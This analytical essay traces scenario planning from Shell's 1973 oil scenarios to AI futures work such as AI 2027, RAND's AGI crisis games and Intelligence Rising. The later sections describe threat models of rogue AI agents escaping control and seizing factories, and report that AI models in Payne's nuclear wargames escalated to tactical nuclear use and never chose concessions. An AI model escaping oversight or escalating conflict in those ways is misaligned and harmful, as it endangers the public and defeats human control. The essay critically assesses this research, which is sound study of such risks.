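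The planners included the B family of scenarios to show that it was implausible. Many managers believed in something like B3, so the planners worked out what it would require and called the requirements the "three miracles". First, Saudi Arabia would have to produce 24 million barrels a day, Africa 13 million, and Alaska and Canada 6 million. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30 percent in each oil province. (If there were only three provinces and the results in each were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 percent.) Second, the producing countries would have to use up their oil to suit their customers. Third, because there would be no spare capacity, there could be no war in the region, serious accident or unexpected peak in demand during the period.

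B3 is the cleverest scenario in the set because it starts from the managers' own baseline, where Kahn had offered readers one to disagree with, and Wack used it to show the managers what would have to happen for their baseline to come true.

Even so, the scenarios mostly failed to change decisions. The managers listened with interest, but over the following months Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. He decided that he should have been trying to change how managers pictured the world rather than to write a good document. For 1973 the planners dropped the B family of scenarios and made the disruption part of the baseline. They told the managers who found and produced oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and the refiners and marketers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. They also added two "phantom"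 scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late, so that managers could work out how much they would regret having prepared too early.

In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, and Arab producers cut supplies.

### How much did Shell foresee?

Shell's planners correctly predicted that the oil price would rise and why, but they were less accurate about when and by how much. They expected the disruption in 1975, when an agreement between the companies and the producers was due for renegotiation. Kleiner writes that they warned of a rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and that the price reached $13 by 1975. Jefferson, who cites the planning books, gives lower forecasts. In January 1971 Shell's forecasters apparently could not imagine a price above $2.75 by 1975, and the most extreme case in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15.

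Wack's article also calls for some caution, because he wrote it twelve years after the event. He presents the image of a canoeist approaching "the rapids" as part of the 1973 scenarios, but Jefferson says that a colleague, Gareth Price, coined the term and that it first appeared in October 1974, a year after the crisis began. Jefferson is not a neutral witness either, because he had quarrels with Wack, and he had not yet joined Shell in 1973.

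Shell was not the only company to anticipate restrictions on oil supply. *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a 1967 BP study that foresaw producers restricting supply. Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, dates Shell's own predictions about the producing states to the late 1960s, before Wack came to London. Kleiner himself says everybody in the industry knew the old arrangements were about to break down, but nobody was prepared to act. If so, Shell's advantage must have come from how it responded to the predictions.

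### The dispute over Shell's success

Kleiner believes the planners' warnings persuaded Shell to practise economies that the oil industry had forgotten during two decades of growth, and so helped the company rise from a weak position in the late 1960s to become one of the industry's two leaders. But people at Exxon, the other leader, had been reading Kahn too, and a company's fortunes over ten years depend on much besides its planning department, so it is hard to tell how much the scenarios helped Shell.

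Shell also made expensive mistakes. In 1973 it bought half of Gulf's nuclear reactor business, and it gave up its share in 1981 after concluding that it could not build the reactor profitably. Jimmy Davidson, who ran group planning at the time, later said that the work of Newland and his colleagues had led directly to Shell's investments in coal and nuclear power. Kleiner lists the oil shock of 1979 among the events that scenarios warned of, but Jefferson says that when he suggested in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, only one other member of the scenario team agreed. Jefferson does credit a scenario called "Hard Times" with helping him talk Shell out of expanding its European refineries in 1981, shortly before oil prices fell.

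Fosbrook concludes that any direct link between the scenarios and better strategy or higher profits is questionable, and attributes the legend to how it was published. The first two articles about the scenarios by Shell insiders, in 1979 and 1980, did not mention Wack. One of them, by the managing director André Bénard, recommended scenarios as better than forecasts at making people think. The story of Wack as a mystical planner who could see the future came later. In 1989 Harriet Rubin, an editor starting a line of business books at Doubleday, commissioned Kleiner to write about Wack as a corporate heretic. Kleiner then ghostwrote books for two of Wack's former colleagues, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus, and worked on Peter Senge's bestseller *The Fifth Discipline*. All three books praised Shell's scenarios, and a reader in the 1990s could have found the story in four or five places without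 realising how many of them involved Kleiner. Schwartz and another Shell planner had meanwhile helped to found Global Business Network, a consulting firm that sold the method.

This explains why the story spread, but it does not show that the scenarios were useless. Fosbrook goes too far in saying that they played no specific role in anticipating the crisis, because Shell's planners plainly described a supply disruption a year before it happened. Whether Shell gained from this is less clear. Even Wilkinson and Kupers, who defend the scenarios and interviewed almost every surviving veteran of the operation, found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies.

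Wilkinson and Kupers reply that the scenarios were never meant to anticipate events. They say that scenarios about a particular project or country led to better decisions, but that the global ones helped only indirectly, by giving managers a common language and a safe way to disagree. In a book marking forty years of the work, Shell (2013) likewise describes a "quiet and stealthy process" that relaxes prejudices over a long period. Wilkinson and Kupers also cite a survey of 77 large companies in which René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz found that formal foresight work improved the ability to notice and respond to change. But the survey covered firms that had invested in foresight, so it cannot show how they would have done without it.

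The reply may be right, but it would fit almost any history. If Shell did well, that could mean the scenarios had opened managers' minds, and if it did badly, that the managers had not listened. One company's history cannot settle the question, but experiments can at least test whether scenarios change people's judgement and in which direction.

### Experiments on scenarios and judgement

The best-known result is that adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more likely. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Their 115 subjects were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group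 estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second cannot be likelier than the first, because every case of invasion and suspension is also a case of suspension. But the average estimate (a geometric mean) was higher for the combined event, at 0.47 percent, than for the suspension alone, at 0.14 percent.

Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller effect with oil. The forecasters put the probability of a 30 percent fall in American oil consumption at 0.22 percent, but put the probability of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36 percent. Tversky and Kahneman thought the gap was narrower because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption thinks of a price rise anyway.

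This is uncomfortable for scenario writers, because each step they add to a story gives it another chance to be wrong but can also make it more convincing. However, people asked only about a diplomatic break may have estimated too low because they did not think of Poland, in which case the added detail reminded the others of a real danger. The experiment shows that the two sets of answers are inconsistent, but not which set was closer to the truth.

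The political psychologist Philip Tetlock came closer to testing accuracy. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported asking specialists how likely Canada was to hold together or break up, then having them work through detailed scenarios of each outcome. Afterwards their probabilities tended to add up to more than 100 percent, as if someone gave Canada a 70 percent chance of holding together and a 50 percent chance of breaking up. The exercise had a larger effect on open-minded experts who drew on many ideas than on those committed to one big theory, although the open-minded group had forecast better in Tetlock's main study. Canada did not break up, so taking the dramatic scenarios more seriously made the experts' forecasts worse.

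Tetlock's finding is the most serious evidence against the claim that scenarios improve prediction, but it comes from cases in which the dramatic change did not happen. Shell's managers in 1972, by contrast, were too sure that the future would resemble the past, so an exercise that made them take disruption more seriously would have moved their expectations in the right direction.

Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, tested scenarios in experiments he reported in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). People generally gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. Wider ranges are an improvement if the first ranges were too narrow, as they usually are in studies of overconfidence, but they would harm someone who was already too unsure to act.

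In a 2015 paper in the *Strategic Management Journal*, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues studied practitioners rather than students, asking experts in the field to judge long-range investments before and after using scenarios. After using a single scenario, the experts thought better or worse of an investment depending on how useful it would be in that future, which supports the worry about reading only one. After working through several, they leaned towards more flexible investments, which is close to Kahn and Mann's contingency design.

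## How AI scenarios and crisis games are made, and what they owe to Kahn

People who study artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, have no past cases to learn from, just as Kahn had none for nuclear war, and they have turned to similar methods. Some write a narrative forecast, a single story with dated events, offered as a serious estimate of what may happen. Others write sets of contrasting futures or run crisis games, in which people play decision-makers facing a written scenario. These similarities do not prove that anyone learned the methods from Kahn, and his influence is much easier to document in some of this work than in the rest.

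### AI 2027

The best-known narrative forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), appeared in April 2025. It describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. During 2027, the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

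The authors wrote the story up to mid-2025, then continued one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and did it again. They used trend extrapolations, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing the first ending, a "race", they added a more hopeful "slowdown" that starts from roughly the same premises.

The authors work forward step by step, much as Kahn did, but their stated goal, unlike his, is "predictive accuracy". Their account of the method names neither Kahn nor Shell. Its stated precedents are the American military's games about Taiwan and a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, which correctly predicted sweeping export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million. Any debt to Kahn therefore seems indirect, perhaps through wargaming.

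For 2025 and 2026, "AI 2027" mostly extends straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, much as Kahn and Wiener did for their surprise-free projection. After that, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, and the forecast becomes far less certain. Its authors thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they described. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

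*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in early 2026 by AI Futures, the group behind the story, compared the first part of the story with events. It estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the predicted score was 85 percent by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, though the group admitted that some were easy. The story's account of how companies train models, for example, was already true when the story came out.

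The group calculated that if progress continued at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story puts in 2027 would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The 65 percent figure depends on the method of averaging. The group averaged by category because seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power. The mean of the individual predictions was 75 percent and the median was 84 percent.

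Measuring pace with a single figure also assumes that the scenario has the right events and only the wrong dates. That is doubtful for the race between companies, where the scenario made an error that waiting longer will not correct. AI 2027 gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but its authors estimate that the real gap between the top American companies was two months at most.

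A critic at Second Thoughts picked out two low scores, 17 percent for how much AI speeds up AI research and 80 percent for revenue. A reply on behalf of *AI 2027* explained that the 80 percent averaged revenue and valuation. Since the grading, revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario, and valuation was about on track. The 17 percent was low mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping researchers in early 2025. AI Futures argued elsewhere that this revision arguably made the grade too harsh, since the speed-up had clearly grown during the year.

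The reply is convincing about revenue, but the research speed-up matters more because everything that happens in 2027 depends on it. In the story, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by 50 percent in early 2026 and by 90 percent by the end of the year. In early 2026 the main evidence was mixed. In a randomised trial, open-source developers took longer with early-2025 AI tools than without them, but in a survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported that AI had roughly doubled their coding output. The authors thought even the survey result implied much less than a doubling of overall research speed, since researchers also have to wait for computing power.

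The story's prediction that new models would be good hackers has held up better. In early 2026, AI Futures judged that models were already very strong at helping people hack. In October, the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI companies were preparing for the aftermath of a catastrophe.

### Sets of AI futures

Other researchers prefer to describe several futures. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a July 2025 RAND paper by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, describes eight. A summary on geopolitic.ro (2025) covers three of them. In "The New '90s", a few centralised projects develop AGI and the United States pulls ahead of everyone else. In "Cold War 2", development is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads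 the world to stop developing AGI.

The first two scenarios differ much as Hudson's canonical variations did, in that changing one condition alters the balance of power. "The Corked Bottle" goes further than Hudson's set, in which growth never stopped, by halting the trend that the other two assume. A government that read all three would have to consider what it would do if its investment in AGI failed.

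RAND's tie to Kahn is institutional, since he worked there for about fourteen years. But he made the canonical variations after he had left for Hudson, so their resemblance to RAND's set doesn't show that one was derived from the other. Both sets have eight members, which is probably a coincidence.

The think tank CFG worked on its own set of AI futures from August 2024 to April 2025. It began by listing 25 factors that might shape the technology, a step it compares with the way Shell builds its energy scenarios. Kahn's analysts had also begun with lists of factors in 1963. Unlike Kahn and Wack, CFG includes no baseline scenario, because it holds that with AI there is "no business-as-usual scenario". That may well be true, but an official who expects AI to change little might reject CFG's set. Wack had included a surprise-free scenario to avoid this reaction.

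### From nuclear proliferation to rogue AI

RAND's crisis games about AGI descend from a well-documented method that dates from thirty years after Kahn left RAND. *“The Day After...” Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) reported on exercises for the Air Force about the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Teams read a scenario in which someone had used a nuclear weapon against the United States, an ally or a neutral country, then had to work out a policy. *The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) traces the name to a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. By 1996 RAND was using the method for exercises about cyberattacks.

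According to the wargaming blog A Horse of Peas, RAND first designed these games as a kind of opinion survey. By running the same game many times with people from Washington's policy community, RAND hoped to find the main schools of thought about each problem. Later the games emphasized "prospective hindsight", in which players who have just lived through an imaginary disaster ask what somebody should have done the day before.

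Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, say the Day After method inspired the AGI games. They do not cite Kahn, but their reason for running the games would have been familiar to him. They expect American policy on AGI to develop mainly through crises, because the technology's effects are too uncertain for the government to legislate for them all in advance, and they think officials can at least prepare for the crises.

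### Robot Insurgency

Each game takes two hours and requires no preparation. In Robot Insurgency, the players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, which advises the president, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The game is set in the near future, and the players assume that the world has changed only in the ways the scenario mentions. The scenario adds one very large surprise to what Kahn called a surprise-free projection.

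In the first turn, the players learn of a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and their motives are unknown.

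RAND ran the game four times in two months, starting in spring 2025. The players' advice in the first turn depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had launched it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so players looked for measures that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. Kahn and Mann had recommended the same approach, which they called contingency design.

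In the second turn, players in all four games wanted to counterattack but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. All four groups also wanted a back channel to China set up before any crisis. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on it. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

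The conflict between the possible responses to China is the most useful result, because it does not depend on how many players noticed it. Anyone can check the reasoning, and officials can look into whether a suitable back channel exists. The finding that identifying the attacker was crucial is weaker evidence, because RAND wrote a scenario with an unknown attacker and asked the players to discuss who it was. They naturally wanted better ways to find out.

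The choice of players also limits what the games can show. RAND invited people for their experience or knowledge of AI, or because others recommended them. Of the fifty players, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organisations, and 11 of the 17 current or former government officials and staff played in the same game. RAND also adjusted the scenario slightly between runs. No comparable group discussed the problem without the game, so the results can't show whether playing it produced better ideas than an ordinary two-hour meeting.

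Nobody in the game plays China or the AI agents. RAND writes both turns in advance, so the players' decisions in the first turn do not change what happens in the second. Kahn and Mann, by contrast, wanted planners to face an enemy who reacted to their plans.

### More games, and what repetition adds

RAND has since run many more games. Rich Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about its first year, and the total is now in the hundreds, according to an undated RAND page. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten games in which 119 participants dealt with a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*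 (Sytsma and colleagues, November 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption. In nearly all of them, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than existing safety nets could cope.

These larger numbers make it less likely that one talkative player or an unusual group produced the result. But, as with Kahn and Mann's bombing simulation, repeating a game does not test the assumptions that every run shares. For example, players who have just faced an engineered pandemic will naturally ask for early warning of one, however many players take part.

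Running a game several times is more informative when players disagree. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which China announces a $200 billion project to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has already done so. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Identifying these groups is close to the original purpose of the Day After method, which was to find the main schools of thought. The games cannot show how common each view is in Washington, because RAND did not choose the players at random.

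### Intelligence Rising

Players face opponents in Intelligence Rising, a game that researchers in Britain and the United States began developing in 2018. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early version in which players run the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers one or two years. The teams negotiate, then take some actions publicly and others in secret. They assign a limited number of AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", where earlier advances unlock later ones, and roll dice to see whether the projects succeed.

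*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. In these games, companies generally ended up racing each other, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its most powerful systems. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation, which usually happened only when governments imposed it.

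The evidence for these patterns is what the three lead facilitators remembered when an independent specialist questioned them. Facilitators also decide the results of many player actions, and the game's rules assume a race. The lessons therefore show how people behave in a race that the designers consider realistic, not whether companies and governments are in such a race.

This is the clearest cited link to Kahn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name him as a pioneer of scenario analysis and trace Shell's approach to his work. But they cite him as part of the field's history, and say they relied more on the literature on traditional wargames when designing the game. They place his scenario work at RAND but cite *The Year 2000*, which he wrote at Hudson. They also say that scenarios helped Shell do much better than its competitors after 1973, but the evidence does not establish this.

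### AI models on Kahn's ladder

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models chose their moves from a list of 30 options that Payne adapted from Kahn's 44-rung escalation ladder. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw only verbal descriptions of them. Both sides moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

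The models played 21 games with 329 turns in all. The table gives the percentage of each model's games in which it reached a given level:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86 | 64 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 29 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64 | 36 | 14 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, the figure that King's College London publicised. Payne's program sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more violent one to simulate accidents, and this caused both of the all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2 in the last column. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

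No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not completely separate the two effects.

In most games the models crossed Kahn's clearest line, the first use of nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that this is evidence about AI models and not about human leaders. They suspect that the models escalate because of their training data. Published work on nuclear strategy, including Kahn's, covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. If they are right, Kahn influenced how the models play as well as the list of moves.

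*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers a different explanation, that the game itself causes the escalation. League and Dawson had AI players act for two nuclear states with a border dispute, and let them set their own aims and make any move they could describe. The players avoided war, and did so again after one side was given new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

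League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they admit they cannot tell whether the free choice of moves or the lack of set goals explains the difference from Payne's results. Their experiment is still a serious objection to treating 95 percent as a measure of how warlike the models are. It also shows an advantage of using AI players, because a researcher can change one condition and run the game again with the same players, which have no memory of the previous game.

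### Do the games inform or persuade?

Lawson's October 2026 essay responded to the Axios report on AI companies' exercises. According to the report, the companies thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They expected it within six to twelve months and were "racing to educate members of Congress". Lawson compared such exercises to sophisticated marketing aimed at legislators. In his view, they repeat a story that cybersecurity advocates have told for thirty years, that disaster is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only afterwards unless it is frightened into acting sooner. He argued that journalists then treat serious people's worry as evidence of the danger.

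Lawson traces this script partly to RAND's exercises of the 1990s. In the 1996 exercise, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on the United States and its partners in the Middle East. Lawson observes that in the actual war with Iran in 2026, cyberattacks had so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. RAND wrote the scenario to explore a possibility, so one wrong guess does not discredit it, but it is a good reason not to cite such a scenario later as evidence of a threat.

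Lawson directs his charge mainly at companies that would benefit from the policies they recommend, and it is strongest against them, particularly when they do not publish their exercises. RAND publishes its scenarios, describes its players and names its donors, so outsiders can see how the design affected the results. Still, informing and persuading are hard to separate in any of these games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that one purpose of Intelligence Rising is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI.

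Lawson accepts that contingency planning is important, and there is some evidence that role-playing helps with it. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast the decisions made in real conflicts. Both experts and novices did very badly when they only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. Groups that acted out the roles and dealt with each other predicted the decisions much more accurately. This supports games with opposing sides more than it supports Robot Insurgency, and the researchers could check these forecasts against known outcomes.

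RAND could learn more from its games by changing them. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players of Robot Insurgency a quick way to identify the attacker, or better-protected infrastructure. Comparing those games with the first four would begin to show whether these measures, which the earlier players had asked for, would have helped them.
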